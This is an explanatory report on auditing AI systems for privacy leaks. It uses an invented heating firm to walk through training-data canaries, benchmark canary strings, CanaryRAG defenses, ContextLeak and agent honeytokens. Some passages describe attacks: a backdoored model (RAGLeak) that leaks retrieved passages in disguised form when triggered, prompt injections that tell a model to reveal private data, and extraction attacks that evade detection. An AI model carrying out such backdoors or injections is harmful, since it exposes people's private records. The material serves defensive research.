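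The documentation also describes several gaps. The prompt rules check only typed text, so the bookkeeper could attach the same spreadsheet as a file without triggering them. The label rule covers emails sent since January 1, 2025 and files stored in SharePoint Online or OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage services. It doesn't cover calendar invitations, which at Tarn may contain the address and time of an engineer's visit. A policy change can take four hours to reach Copilot, so testing it immediately may give the wrong result.

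The citations can also leak information, since a file name like "Redundancies in March" gives away the document's main point. Tarn can use a separate setting, Restricted Content Discovery, to hide a whole SharePoint site from Copilot.

### When Copilot ignored the labels

In early 2026, Copilot Chat picked up emails with confidential labels from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where a data-loss-prevention policy should have excluded them. Other folders do not appear to have had the problem. Customers first reported it on January 21, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft confirmed it in an advisory dated February 3 and blamed an error in its code.

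Microsoft was still rolling out a fix on February 10, 20 days after the first reports. GMX later reported that the company had deployed a configuration update worldwide. Microsoft told the BBC that the emails were ones the user had written. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the folders presumably held entire threads, including messages from other people.

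Copilot answers each user with that user's own permissions, so the fault should not have shown anyone an email they couldn't already open. But the confidential text did enter Copilot's context, and an attacker could have tried to extract it with a hidden instruction like the one in EchoLeak. How long the fault existed before customers noticed it is also unclear. Office 365 IT Pros asked whether it had always been there or had come in with a later change.

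The site's author tested the rule by sending a message labeled "Confidential" about an invented Project Bunny, then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The fix had already reached the author's account, so the test shows only that the rule worked after the fix.

Tarn can extend this test by putting a labeled message about a different invented project in each mail folder, then asking Copilot about every project. A test of the inbox alone would have passed throughout the fault. Because Microsoft can change Copilot at any time, Tarn should repeat the test every month or so, even if its own settings haven't changed.

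## Planting canaries in training data to measure memorization

Screening tools inspect text as it moves, so they can't show what a model has already learned. Tarn Heating can delete the key-box codes it finds in old customer chats before fine-tuning on them, but it may miss some. Questioning the chatbot afterward won't reveal codes that the model has memorized only weakly. A more sensitive test is to plant invented codes in the training data, then measure whether the trained model assigns them a higher probability than codes that weren't in the data.

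### Why half of the canaries stay out

Suppose Tarn writes 200 chats with invented customers and gives each customer a random six-digit code. It randomly picks 100 of the chats to add to the fine-tuning data and holds out the other 100. It then trains the model with the same settings it plans to use for the real one, calculates the probability that the model assigns to each of the 200 chats, and compares the two groups.

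The scores would mean very little without the held-out group, because a model assigns a high probability to a fluent chat about boiler pressure whether or not it trained on that chat. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Fine-tuning on Tarn's real chats also makes every Tarn-style chat more probable, including those the model never saw. This affects both groups equally, so any remaining difference must come from the model having seen particular chats.

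The choice of which canaries to insert and which to hold out has to be random. If one employee wrote all the inserted chats and another wrote the held-out ones, the test might only detect the difference in writing style. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the earlier success in telling a language model's training text from other text came from differences of this kind.

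### Exposure

For a short secret such as a code, Carlini and colleagues defined a measure called exposure, which compares the canary with every other value it could have had. A thief without the model has to guess at random. If there are |R| possible codes, finding the right one takes |R|/2 guesses on average. A thief who can read the model's probabilities can try the most probable code first, then the next, and reach the right one after as many guesses as its rank in that list. The model therefore reduces the work by a factor of (|R|/2) / rank. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is log₂|R| − log₂(rank) − 1, and Carlini and colleagues drop the 1, since it is the same for every canary:

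exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so the maximum exposure is log₂ of a billion, or about 29.9, which a canary reaches at rank 1. At rank 1,000, the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0, or about 19.9.

| Canary's rank | Nine-digit number | Six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
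| Halfway down the list | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A six-digit code with an exposure of 19.9 is the model's first guess, but a nine-digit number with the same exposure would still take 1,000 guesses. Tarn should therefore compare exposures only between secrets of the same kind. In the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, the poisoned data raised the median exposure of a six-digit number from 6.8 to 12.1.

High exposures sometimes occur by luck. A code that was not in the training data is equally likely to land anywhere in the list, so its chance of reaching an exposure of *x* or more is 1 in 2^*x*. For an exposure of 10, that is 1 in 1,024. If the model had memorized none of 100 canaries, there would still be about a 9 percent chance that at least one reached 10. A median of 10 across all 100 would be very unlikely to occur by luck.

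Tarn can score all million possible codes for each canary. When the set of possible codes is larger, auditors score a random sample instead. If a canary scores better than all 10,000 sampled alternatives, its exposure is probably 13 or more, but the sample is too small to show how much more. To estimate higher exposures, Carlini and colleagues fit a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolate.

Exposure measures what a determined thief could learn, which may be far more than an ordinary user would see. When Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in the training text of a small model, the number ranked first among all billion possibilities. But the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who let it continue the sentence would not have got the secret. Someone who already knew part of a number could have done better. Another small model, whose training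 text contained an invented social security number in one sentence, completed the number when given its first few digits.

Google used exposure to test Smart Compose, a feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the personal emails of millions of users. The researchers inserted phrases of random words between 1 and 10,000 times among a billion sequences. The rarest had negligible exposure, and even the phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for their extraction methods to recover it. Such tests also help developers choose between training settings. Carlini and colleagues trained two models with different settings to almost the same accuracy, and one memorized the canary far more strongly than the other.

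### Membership inference and the measure μ

Exposure needs a list of alternatives, and there is no such list for a whole chat or email. Auditors use membership inference instead, and a common score compares the text's probability before and after fine-tuning:

*s*(text) = log P(text | fine-tuned model) − log P(text | original model)

Subtracting the second term removes the effect of how ordinary the text already was. If the logarithm rises from −180 to −150 for an odd chat and from −120 to −110 for a routine one, the routine chat is still more probable. But the odd chat is more likely to have been in the training data, because its logarithm rose by 30 and the routine chat's by only 10.

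The auditor then picks a threshold and labels every text that scores above it as training data. The share of inserted canaries above the threshold is the true positive rate, and the share of held-out canaries above it is the false positive rate. Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often summarize them with a single number, μ. Picture the held-out scores as a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the inserted scores as the same curve centered on μ. The larger μ is, the less the two curves overlap. At any threshold,

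μ = Φ⁻¹(true positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674 and Φ⁻¹(0.25) is −0.674. An attack with 75 percent true positives and 25 percent false positives therefore has a μ of 0.674 + 0.674, or about 1.35. Guessing at random gives 0.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, treat a μ above 1.35 as a concerning leak. They report the largest μ over many thresholds, so chance alone can produce a small positive value. They add half a canary to each count so that perfect separation gives a finite μ, which is 7.17 with 3,000 canaries in each group.

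### Canaries that a language model writes

Mitchell and colleagues, all at Google, ran the most thorough recent test of canary designs. They fine-tuned Gemma3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, on about 466,000 of the Enron emails. As many companies do, they trained a small add-on to the weights and left the weights unchanged. For each design, they made 6,000 canaries, put 3,000 in the training data and held out the rest. Each inserted canary appeared 1, 3, 10 or 30 times, depending on the run.

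The researchers generated their own canaries by asking a language model for a realistic internal email from a large American energy company around the year 2000, with details that would make the email unique. They raised the temperature to make the wording more random. At a temperature of 0.8, the model wrote a plausible note about a propane delivery delayed by track repairs. At 2.0, the email began normally and then broke down into word fragments in several alphabets. For comparison, the researchers also used random tokens, real Enron emails that they had kept out of the training set, real openings with model-written endings, a template filled with invented personal details, and pairs of rare tokens repeated 30 times.

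The high-temperature canaries gave the strongest membership signal, and at the highest temperatures the audit separated inserted from held-out canaries perfectly. Canaries made of random tokens gave a weaker signal unless each appeared 30 times. The researchers also gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and tested whether it could produce the next 10. Temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best here, since a model is more likely to reproduce text that is not too strange.

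The best temperature also depended on how much the fine-tuning could change the model. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma3 model, the smallest add-on memorized fairly ordinary text most easily, at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0. The best temperature rose to 1.5 with a medium add-on and 2.0 with the largest. When the researchers trained all the weights, everything above 1.0, including random tokens, reached the ceiling. A company that trains a small add-on and audits it with random strings could therefore underestimate how much the model retains of ordinary customer records.

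Another test used differential privacy with very little noise. The formal guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or about 570 on more realistic assumptions. Since a μ of 7.17 already means near-perfect identification, neither bound guarantees any real privacy. The measured leak was far smaller with canaries that appeared only once, but some of the model-written canaries still gave a measured μ above 1.35. None of the other designs did, so an auditor who used only those would have seen no cause for concern.

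This evidence comes from a single collection of emails, and the canaries replaced an unusually large share of the training data, 6.4 percent at 10 repetitions and nearly 20 percent at 30. The researchers chose such large shares to get clear statistics, and they expect a company to use fewer canaries. They also found that many repetitions of the strangest canaries made the model worse at predicting ordinary email.

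They also recommend planting the canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model that customers will use. Tarn can safely do this because the customers in the canaries are invented. It would also have to write its own prompt, asking for chats between a boiler company and its customers.

### Leaks through synthetic data

Some companies fine-tune a model on private records, use it to generate synthetic ones, and share only those. If Tarn gave a software supplier 10,000 synthetic chats instead of the real ones, the supplier could not query the model, but the chats might still reveal something about the originals.

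In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) compared how well an attacker can detect canaries from a model's probabilities and from the synthetic text it generates. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on either movie reviews or news articles. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen inserted canary scores higher than a randomly chosen held-out one, so guessing gives 0.5. An attacker with access to the model's probabilities reached 0.91 to 0.999. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text and counted which words followed which reached at most 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model.

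The synthetic text contained almost no copied passages. Eight-word runs from a canary were about equally rare whether or not the model had trained on it. The signal came from slight changes in which words occurred together. Tarn could therefore find no real customers' sentences in its synthetic chats and still be leaking information about who was in the originals.

Meeus and colleagues also found that strange canaries, which models memorize best, barely influenced the synthetic text. A model asked for a movie review writes something like a normal review, without producing anything close to the odd sequence it memorized. Canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending worked better. For the movie reviews, canaries with a 30-word ordinary opening gave an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for those without one.

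Mitchell and colleagues used a stronger attack. They had each fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on those emails, and tested the second model for the original canaries. Faint traces of the canaries, spread over thousands of emails, add up in the second model's weights. The table shows the results.

| Canary | μ after 10 repetitions | Share found at 1% false positives, 10 repetitions | μ after 3 repetitions |
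|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17.2% | 0.70 |
| Model-written, temperature 2.0 | 2.50 | 32.7% | 0.36 |
| Model-written, temperature 3.0 | 2.52 | 24.3% | 0.26 |
| Real opening, model-written ending | 2.04 | 17.2% | 0.39 |
| Real emails | 1.45 | 12.3% | Not tested |
| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2.4% | Not tested |

Counting word pairs, as Meeus and colleagues had done, gave a μ of at most 0.27 on the same emails, little better than chance. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which normally uses several extra models that Mitchell and colleagues did not train. The last column matters most for Tarn, because a typical customer appears in only a few chats. At three repetitions, every result was below 1.35, and the plainest canaries were the easiest to find. Releasing synthetic chats would be much safer than releasing the model, but a customer whose details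 recur in many chats could still be identifiable.

### Random strings can make a model look safe

Developers often test their models with strings of random tokens, but Panda and colleagues argue that this systematically understates how much the models leak. They added a one-token secret to the end of an ordinary text and varied how they chose the token. Some secrets were the rarest tokens in the training data, some formed unlikely pairs with the token before, and some were new tokens that they added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere else.

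On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, their canaries let an attacker identify 49.6 percent of the inserted texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for random canaries. These rates correspond to μ values of about 2.3, above the 1.35 line, and 0.6, below it.

New tokens work well because a model keeps a separate row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts that row directly only when the token appears in the data, so a model that has seen a new token even once treats it quite differently. No customer's record contains such a token, so the result is a worst case, not an estimate for typical records, but it is still useful for checking a privacy guarantee. Under a differential privacy guarantee of strength ε, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of roughly e^ε. For models with a guaranteed ε of 4, or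 a factor of about 55, audits with new tokens measured an average ε of at least 0.97, while audits with random canaries measured only 0.09.

Near-copies also make a passage easier to detect. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, put artificial passages of 100 tokens into public-domain books, 10 times each, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. An attack detected the passages with an AUC of 0.90 when the 10 copies were identical, 0.87 when each copy had 4 different tokens replaced, and 0.68 when each had 32 replaced, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Near-copies are common in practice. In The Pile, a widely used training collection, almost 30 percent of the repeated passages also had at least one near-copy that differed by four tokens or fewer.

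Tarn may therefore count a customer's service note as appearing once when the chats contain a dozen slightly different versions. Removing exact duplicates would not remove most of them. Tarn should also check that its inserted and held-out canaries aren't near-copies of each other, since training on one would raise the other's score and make the leak look smaller than it is.

### The same canary can give opposite readings

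In October 2026, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues showed in *Unmasking the Secret Code* how much a result can depend on the set-up. They fine-tuned several recent models on canaries with four-digit codes or longer reference codes. The table gives their results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that they trained to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Its canaries had four-digit codes, so the highest possible exposure was 13.3.

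| Comparison | Median exposure in the first case | Median exposure in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Code visible in the customer's message, 64 appearances; code hidden there, 16 appearances | Below 1.2 | 13.3 |
| 4 appearances, every canary equally often; 4 appearances, among canaries that appear more often | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 8 appearances early in training; 8 appearances late, with a constant learning rate | 3.7 | 13.3 |
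| 8 appearances early in training; 8 appearances late, with a learning rate that falls over the run | 8.8 | 1.3 |

The first row shows the largest effect. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model learns to predict only the assistant's replies, with the customer's messages as context. Every canary had its code in the reply. If the customer's message also contained the code, the model learned to copy it. When the researchers later put a different code in the message, the model copied the new one every time, and when they removed the code, it could not recall the original. If the message did not contain the code, the model could produce it only by memorizing it. When the message contained the code in a disguised form, such as a list of fruits standing for digits, memorization generally fell between these two cases.

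At Tarn, a chat in which the customer types the key-box code and the agent repeats it is probably fairly safe, because the model can copy the code from the customer's message instead of memorizing it. The dangerous chats are those in which the agent reads the code off a screen and mentions it first, so Tarn should plant its canaries in chats of that kind. It should also check whether its training software ignores the customer's messages. If the software trains the model to predict them too, the model has to predict the code where the customer first types it, before there is anything to copy.

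The second row complicates the common practice of inserting some canaries once and others tens or thousands of times. Carlini and colleagues suggest this to see how memorization grows with repetition, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the frequent canaries make the model memorize the rare ones better. In one small model, canaries that appeared twice seemed detectable in a run with mixed repetition counts but undetectable when every canary appeared twice. Tarn can avoid this by repeating every canary the same number of times within a run. But its real chats may contain some codes many times and others once, and nobody knows how strongly the frequent ones affect the rest.

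The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, probably explains much of the difference between the last two rows. If the rate is constant, the model memorizes the last examples most strongly because later training hasn't overwritten them, but if the rate falls during training, the last examples barely move the weights. Spreading the canaries evenly through the run would give Tarn a fairer average than putting them all at the end.

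Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to test each canary with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, and to report exposure separately from the share of codes that the model produces. They caution that their figures don't measure the risk to real private records. A low result from one arrangement of canaries is poor evidence of how another arrangement would score.

### Canary strings in benchmark files

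In the examples so far, the auditor trained the model and can read its probabilities. Canaries can also provide evidence about models that other companies trained. The best-known example comes from benchmarks, the sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training data, a high score may only reflect memorization.

In 2022, BIG-bench, a large collection of such tests, included a unique string of characters in its files, with a request that developers leave any document containing it out of their training data. Other benchmarks adopted the string or added to it. The string protects a benchmark only if developers filter for it.

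Several later models could reproduce the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* found that Gemini 3 did so reliably. The chance of a model guessing a long random string is negligible, so each model's training data included at least one document with the string. No held-out group is needed to show this.

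That document may not have been a benchmark file, because people also quote the string in blog posts about AI testing. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4, whose base version recalled large portions of the code for 4 of 19 benchmark tasks tested, according to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024). For Gemini, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* says that Google has confirmed it doesn't filter by canary string. A commenter on the post with direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google instead removes text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not the string is present. This could catch a question copied without the string, but it can't catch a benchmark that Google doesn't know about. The reproduced string doesn't show which method worked better.

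*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses a canary to distinguish ordinary contamination from a leak. Its makers published the string in a public repository and attached it to every item in an unpublished set of questions. If a developer never had access to the repository and its model still produces the string, they conclude that the private questions leaked. But a developer who crawls the web can hardly prove that it never collected the repository's pages. Using different strings for the public and private sets would distinguish the two cases directly, just as Tarn needs a different invented customer in each data store.

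*AgentFairBench* checks first for an exact copy of its canary string and then for a near match, since a model may reproduce the string with a few errors. The threshold for a near match must be strict because only the last 6 of the string's 28 characters are random. The other 22 spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", so a model that had only heard of the benchmark could guess them and give an answer at least 79 percent similar to the real string.

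### Proving that somebody trained on your text

Tarn publishes boiler guides on its website and may want to know whether an AI developer trained on them without permission. A planted sequence that appears nowhere else could provide evidence. As with its own model, Tarn compares the probability that the developer's model assigns to the planted sequence with the probabilities it assigns to random sequences that Tarn could have chosen but didn't. This limits the risk of a false accusation.

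Models trained on huge collections of text don't memorize canary sequences easily. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) tested them on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Sequences shorter than 50 tokens could not be detected even with 100 repetitions, but longer ones could be, with up to 1,000 repetitions. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) used file hashes already on the web. They could reliably detect a hash in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, if it occurred at least 90 times in the training data.

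A small website would struggle to reach those counts, and developers often delete repeated passages before training. Shilov and colleagues suggest using slightly different copies, which models memorize almost as well as identical ones. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes inventing facts and describing them in ordinary prose. The owner can then test a finished chatbot without access to the model's probabilities, by asking it a question and checking whether it gives the invented answer more often than control answers. Tarn would have to publish false information about boilers, which is a form of data poisoning and could mislead its customers.

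Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, reports much better prospects for canaries that human readers wouldn't notice, such as a rare word or an odd identifier in a code comment. Over 36,000 trials, the method distinguished models trained on the marked text from those that weren't with an AUC of 0.892. Weinberg calculates a likelihood ratio of about 73 to 1 under the most favorable conditions and suggests that this is strong enough for court.

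Weinberg trained no models for these trials. In each trial, a program drew 30 random numbers from a bell curve to stand in for a model's responses to the canary questions. For a "trained" model, the program raised the curve's average by an amount Weinberg set with a formula loosely based on earlier research into memorization. The results largely follow from that formula. For the largest model and the highest share of marked documents, the formula raises the average by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Comparing 30 canary responses with 30 controls should then give a test score of about 0.6 × √15, or 2.3, and *SIGIL* reports 2.35. The ranking of the canary types and the apparent resistance to paraphrasing also come from the simulation.

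Weinberg acknowledges this as a limitation of the paper and names tests on real models as the main next step. The 73 to 1 ratio has therefore not yet been shown to hold for any real model. To plan around real results, Tarn would have to assume that a canary needs between 90 and 1,000 copies in the training data before anyone could detect it.

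## Planting canaries in documents, prompts and credentials to catch leaks

An auditor who plants canaries in training data looks for them once, after the training run, but canaries in the data that a chatbot or agent uses while it runs can raise an alarm during a leak or soon after. The alarm's usefulness depends on where the canary is, because that determines who sees the alert and how much data has leaked by then. Tarn Heating could plant canaries in seven places.

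| Where the canary sits | Who sees the alert | When |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that the system retrieves for an answer | Tarn's software, which can stop the answer | Before the copied text reaches the user |
| Examples inside a prompt | A tester at Tarn | During a test, before launch |
| Credentials that an agent can read | Tarn's output filter, and whoever monitors the decoy account | As the agent writes, or later, when a thief tries to log in |
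| A decoy service on the office network | Tarn's administrator | When an intruder's agent makes contact |
| Files on a shared drive | The AI provider, or Tarn if it runs the filter itself | When somebody submits the text to a chatbot |
| Each customer's records | Tarn, in its logs | When a record turns up in another customer's chat |
| Documents that Tarn licenses to other companies | Tarn | When Tarn questions the suspect chatbot, perhaps months later |

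### In retrieved passages

Attacks that copy a knowledge base question by question rely on the chatbot repeating the passages it has fetched. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense called CanaryRAG, which is based on StackGuard's idea of a value that changes only when something has gone wrong. CanaryRAG is one of the few chatbot canaries that can stop a leak partway through.

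After the search, CanaryRAG's software inserts short random strings at the start of the sentences in the retrieved passages, then sends the passages to the model. The stored documents don't change, so Tarn would need no new index or retraining. The model ignores the strings when it answers an ordinary question, but tends to copy them if it copies a passage word for word.

The software then checks the answer as the model writes it. It collects the output in buffers at least as long as the longest string and searches each neighboring pair together, so it can catch a string split across two buffers. With buffers of 10 tokens, it holds back the first 10 until the next 10 arrive, searches all 20, and releases the first 10 if it finds nothing. If it finds a string, it ends the answer there. Because the strings come at the start of sentences, it can usually do so before a copied sentence reaches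 the user.

An attacker who knows about the strings may try to keep them out of the answer, or disguise the answer so that the software doesn't recognize them. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second, hidden generation at the same time. A small model receives one of the retrieved passages and the user's message, and is told to reproduce the passage. The strings should appear in its output. If the user's message suppresses or disguises them in the main answer, it will probably do the same here, and the software raises an alarm when more than one string is missing.

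Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG on three chatbots that used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and held 500 passages each. They attacked each chatbot with the extraction programs of Di Maio and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues, allowing up to 1,500 attempts per attack. To make the test harder for the defense, they gave the attackers 10 opening questions on the right subject. A passage counted as stolen if an answer closely matched it in both wording and meaning. The ranges in the table cover the two attacks. RAGFort is an earlier defense that reorganizes the index and restricts what the model may write.

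| Documents | No defense | Summarizing passages first | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-patient conversations | 73 to 97% | 65 to 76% | 38 to 50% | 1.6 to 2.4% |
| Wikipedia | 50 to 78% | 10 to 67% | 37 to 42% | 5.4 to 8.8% |
| Biomedical texts | 63 to 71% | 29 to 43% | 38 to 54% | 0.2 to 0.4% |

On average, CanaryRAG cut the share of stolen passages to 4 percent of the undefended level, compared with 67 percent for summarizing and 60 percent for RAGFort. The attacker in the experiment could continue after every alarm, which a real company would not allow. CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08 to 0.15 percent of harmless questions, and answer quality hardly changed. It used 1.9 times as much computation per question, but users waited little longer because the hidden run happens alongside the visible one.

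The hidden run matters most against attackers who know about the defense. Xie and colleagues simulated these attackers only on the medical chatbot. Some tried to keep the strings out of the answer, and others tried to disguise the answer. With the hidden run, CanaryRAG detected 94.1 percent of the first kind of attempt and 95.6 percent of the second, compared with 51.8 and 23.4 percent without it.

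Xie and colleagues suggest blocking an account only after several alarms within a set number of questions, so that one false alarm doesn't lock out a customer. At a false positive rate of 0.15 percent, a customer who asks 100 questions has a 14 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm, but only about a 0.05 percent chance of causing three or more. If the true rate at Tarn were 1 percent, the chance of three or more would be 8 percent, and Tarn would need a higher threshold. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but a customer whose question sets off an alarm will probably ask it again in similar words.

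If CanaryRAG catches 94.1 percent of malicious messages and Tarn blocks the account at the third alarm, a thief would get an average of 0.19 messages through per account. Copying a store of 2,000 passages takes 400 successful messages, so the thief would need about 2,100 accounts. This assumes the misses are random. A thief who found a wording that CanaryRAG always missed would need only one account.

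CanaryRAG aims to stop people from copying the collection, and Xie and colleagues say that it does not guarantee the privacy of any single fact. If a stranger asks for the key-box code at 14 Mill Lane and the record is in the chatbot's context, the answer may be just six digits, with no canary string to detect. Only an access check can prevent that. Xie and colleagues also exclude thieves who would accept a paraphrase, arguing that it loses too much detail to rebuild the documents. A competitor might not need that detail, since Wang and colleagues built a working rival chatbot from paraphrased answers.

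Tarn should leave the strings out of text that people are allowed to copy. Otherwise a customer who asks for the exact wording of a warranty clause will set off the alarm.

### When the model itself has a backdoor

CanaryRAG assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack in which somebody has. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned model, and a company downloads it for a chatbot that answers from private documents. The attacker then uses the chatbot as any customer would. When a question contains the attacker's trigger, the model writes out the retrieved passages in a disguised form that the attacker can turn back into readable text. The attacker needs no access to the company's documents or search system.

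Chen and colleagues planted this backdoor in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. For comparison, they tested an older backdoor that copies the retrieved passages word for word. They counted an attempt as successful if the recovered text overlapped heavily with those passages. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models.

| Documents | RAGLeak, no defense | RAGLeak against CanaryRAG | Word-for-word backdoor against CanaryRAG |
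|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 91 to 100% | 89 to 99% | 0 to 1% |
| Company emails | 58 to 73% | 57 to 63% | 0 to 1% |
| Program code | 86 to 88% | 79 to 87% | 2 to 12% |

CanaryRAG lowered RAGLeak's success rate by at most 10 percentage points in any setting. The figures for program code exaggerate the attack, because even models with no backdoor scored 40 to 44 percent, since an ordinary answer to a coding question tends to resemble the code it draws on. On medical conversations and emails, models with no backdoor scored at most 1 percent, so those figures are a fair measure of the theft.

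The hidden run probably failed because it uses a separate model. In Xie and colleagues' design, the defender chooses a small model for that run, and a trigger has no effect on a model without the backdoor. The small model would reproduce the strings as expected, and the check would pass. Doing the hidden run on the suspect model itself might work better, since the trigger should make it disguise the strings there too, but that is a guess Tarn would have to test.

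After further fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor still worked 54 to 100 percent of the time, so Tarn could not count on its own fine-tuning to clean a model from an unknown publisher. Checking permissions before the search would still limit the damage.

### In the examples inside a prompt

Instead of fine-tuning a model, a company can show it what to do by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, a technique called in-context learning. If Tarn copied 20 real customer chats into its system prompt as examples of good service, the chatbot would have those chats in its context in every conversation with a visitor.

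In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how much such examples leak. They put one canary among the examples in a randomly chosen half of the runs, asked the same question every time, and guessed from each answer whether the canary was there. The design resembles the audit of training data but needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities. The guesses are right 50 percent of the time if nothing leaks and every time if the leak is complete.

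The canaries were random strings of letters and digits, rare words, or false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west. The random strings generally worked best. Choi and colleagues then set up defenses of increasing strength. The first two were instructions modeled on winning entries from a competition to protect secrets in prompts. The third was a filter in which GPT-5 read each answer and replaced it with "None" if it detected a leak.

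An ordinary prompt injection, which told the model to ignore its instructions and reveal its private data, did no better than chance against the GPT-5 filter. The canary question still gave a complete leak on all three models tested, including GPT-4.1. It succeeded because it only needed the model to answer differently when the canary was present, not to reveal private text. A filter that looks for secrets can miss that difference when the answer is a harmless-looking word.

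This is a worst case because the questioner already knows what the canary looks like. At Tarn, the equivalent would be someone who already has the text of a particular complaint and wants to confirm that it is in the prompt. They would learn that the complaint exists in Tarn's files, which may itself be private, but they wouldn't be reading a chat they had never seen.

Choi and colleagues also tested defenses based on differential privacy. One of them divides the examples into groups, gets an answer from each group, and adds random noise to the count of votes before choosing the winner. The canary test gives a lower bound on the privacy parameter ε of such a system:

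ε ≥ max( ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) )

TPR and FPR are the tester's true and false positive rates. If these are 60 and 10 percent, the first term is ln 6, or about 1.8, and the second is about 0.8. This would show that a system with a guaranteed ε of 1 had exceeded its limit, provided that the test had enough runs to rule out chance. The measured leak rose with the guaranteed ε, as it should, but at high ε it stayed well below the guaranteed limit because splitting the examples into groups gives some privacy before any noise is added.

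The divided system was less accurate than an ordinary prompt even without noise, because each group sees only some of the examples. Tarn can solve the problem more easily by writing 20 invented chats for its prompt. The canary test then matters mainly for companies that have to use real examples.

### In an agent's credentials

An agent may have passwords or access keys in its context so that it can use its tools, and a hidden instruction in an email could make it reveal them. A honeytoken is a fake credential placed in the same context for a thief to take. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) studies how to make these decoys convincing and how to set the alarm.

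Decoys built from a template can be recognizable by a fixed beginning or an unusual mix of characters. Chauhan and Revankar instead counted how often each character follows another in real credentials of each format, added noise so that no single credential influenced the counts much, and generated decoys from the noisy counts. The decoys then had to pass several statistical tests for telling them apart from real credentials.

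The alarm scores how closely each of the agent's outputs resembles the planted decoys, because a model may reproduce a credential with small changes. Chauhan and Revankar set the threshold by conformal calibration, which needs only a collection of outputs known to be harmless. With 999 harmless outputs and a target false positive rate of 1 percent, for example, the threshold is the 990th lowest score, and the next harmless output has at most a 1 percent chance of scoring higher. In their small test, 99.8 percent of harmless outputs stayed within the threshold, against a target of 99 percent. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent's normal work changes, so Tarn would have to recalibrate after giving the agent a new kind of task.

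A decoy works only if the thief takes it. With *m* real credentials and *k* decoys in view, and a thief who picks one at random, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

where β is the share of stolen decoys that the alarm misses. Suppose Tarn's agent can see three real credentials, for the calendar, the customer database and the mailbox, and that β is 1 percent. One decoy gives a 25 percent chance of an alarm, and nine decoys give 74 percent. If something in the context shows which credential opens the mailbox, the thief can simply take that one and the chance falls to nearly zero. The formula also points to a better arrangement. If the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials and the model never sees them, *m* is zero and every credential in the context is a decoy.

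A detector that looked only for planted credentials, or honeytokens, in the agent's text caught 30 percent of the published prompt-injection attacks it was tested on and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless requests. A honeytoken detector caught only 6 percent of the thefts in a test of 50 invented 20-turn conversations, where the thief took a secret a little at a time. Chauhan and Revankar's alternative estimates how many bits of the secret each reply reveals and blocks the conversation when the total reaches a set limit. It caught 90 percent of the thefts with no false blocks. Its estimate for one reply can't exceed about 4.1 bits, so it would miss a credential that leaked all at once, and a thief who keeps conversations short may finish before the total reaches the limit. The two methods complement each other, though the evidence comes from a small test that the researchers wrote themselves.

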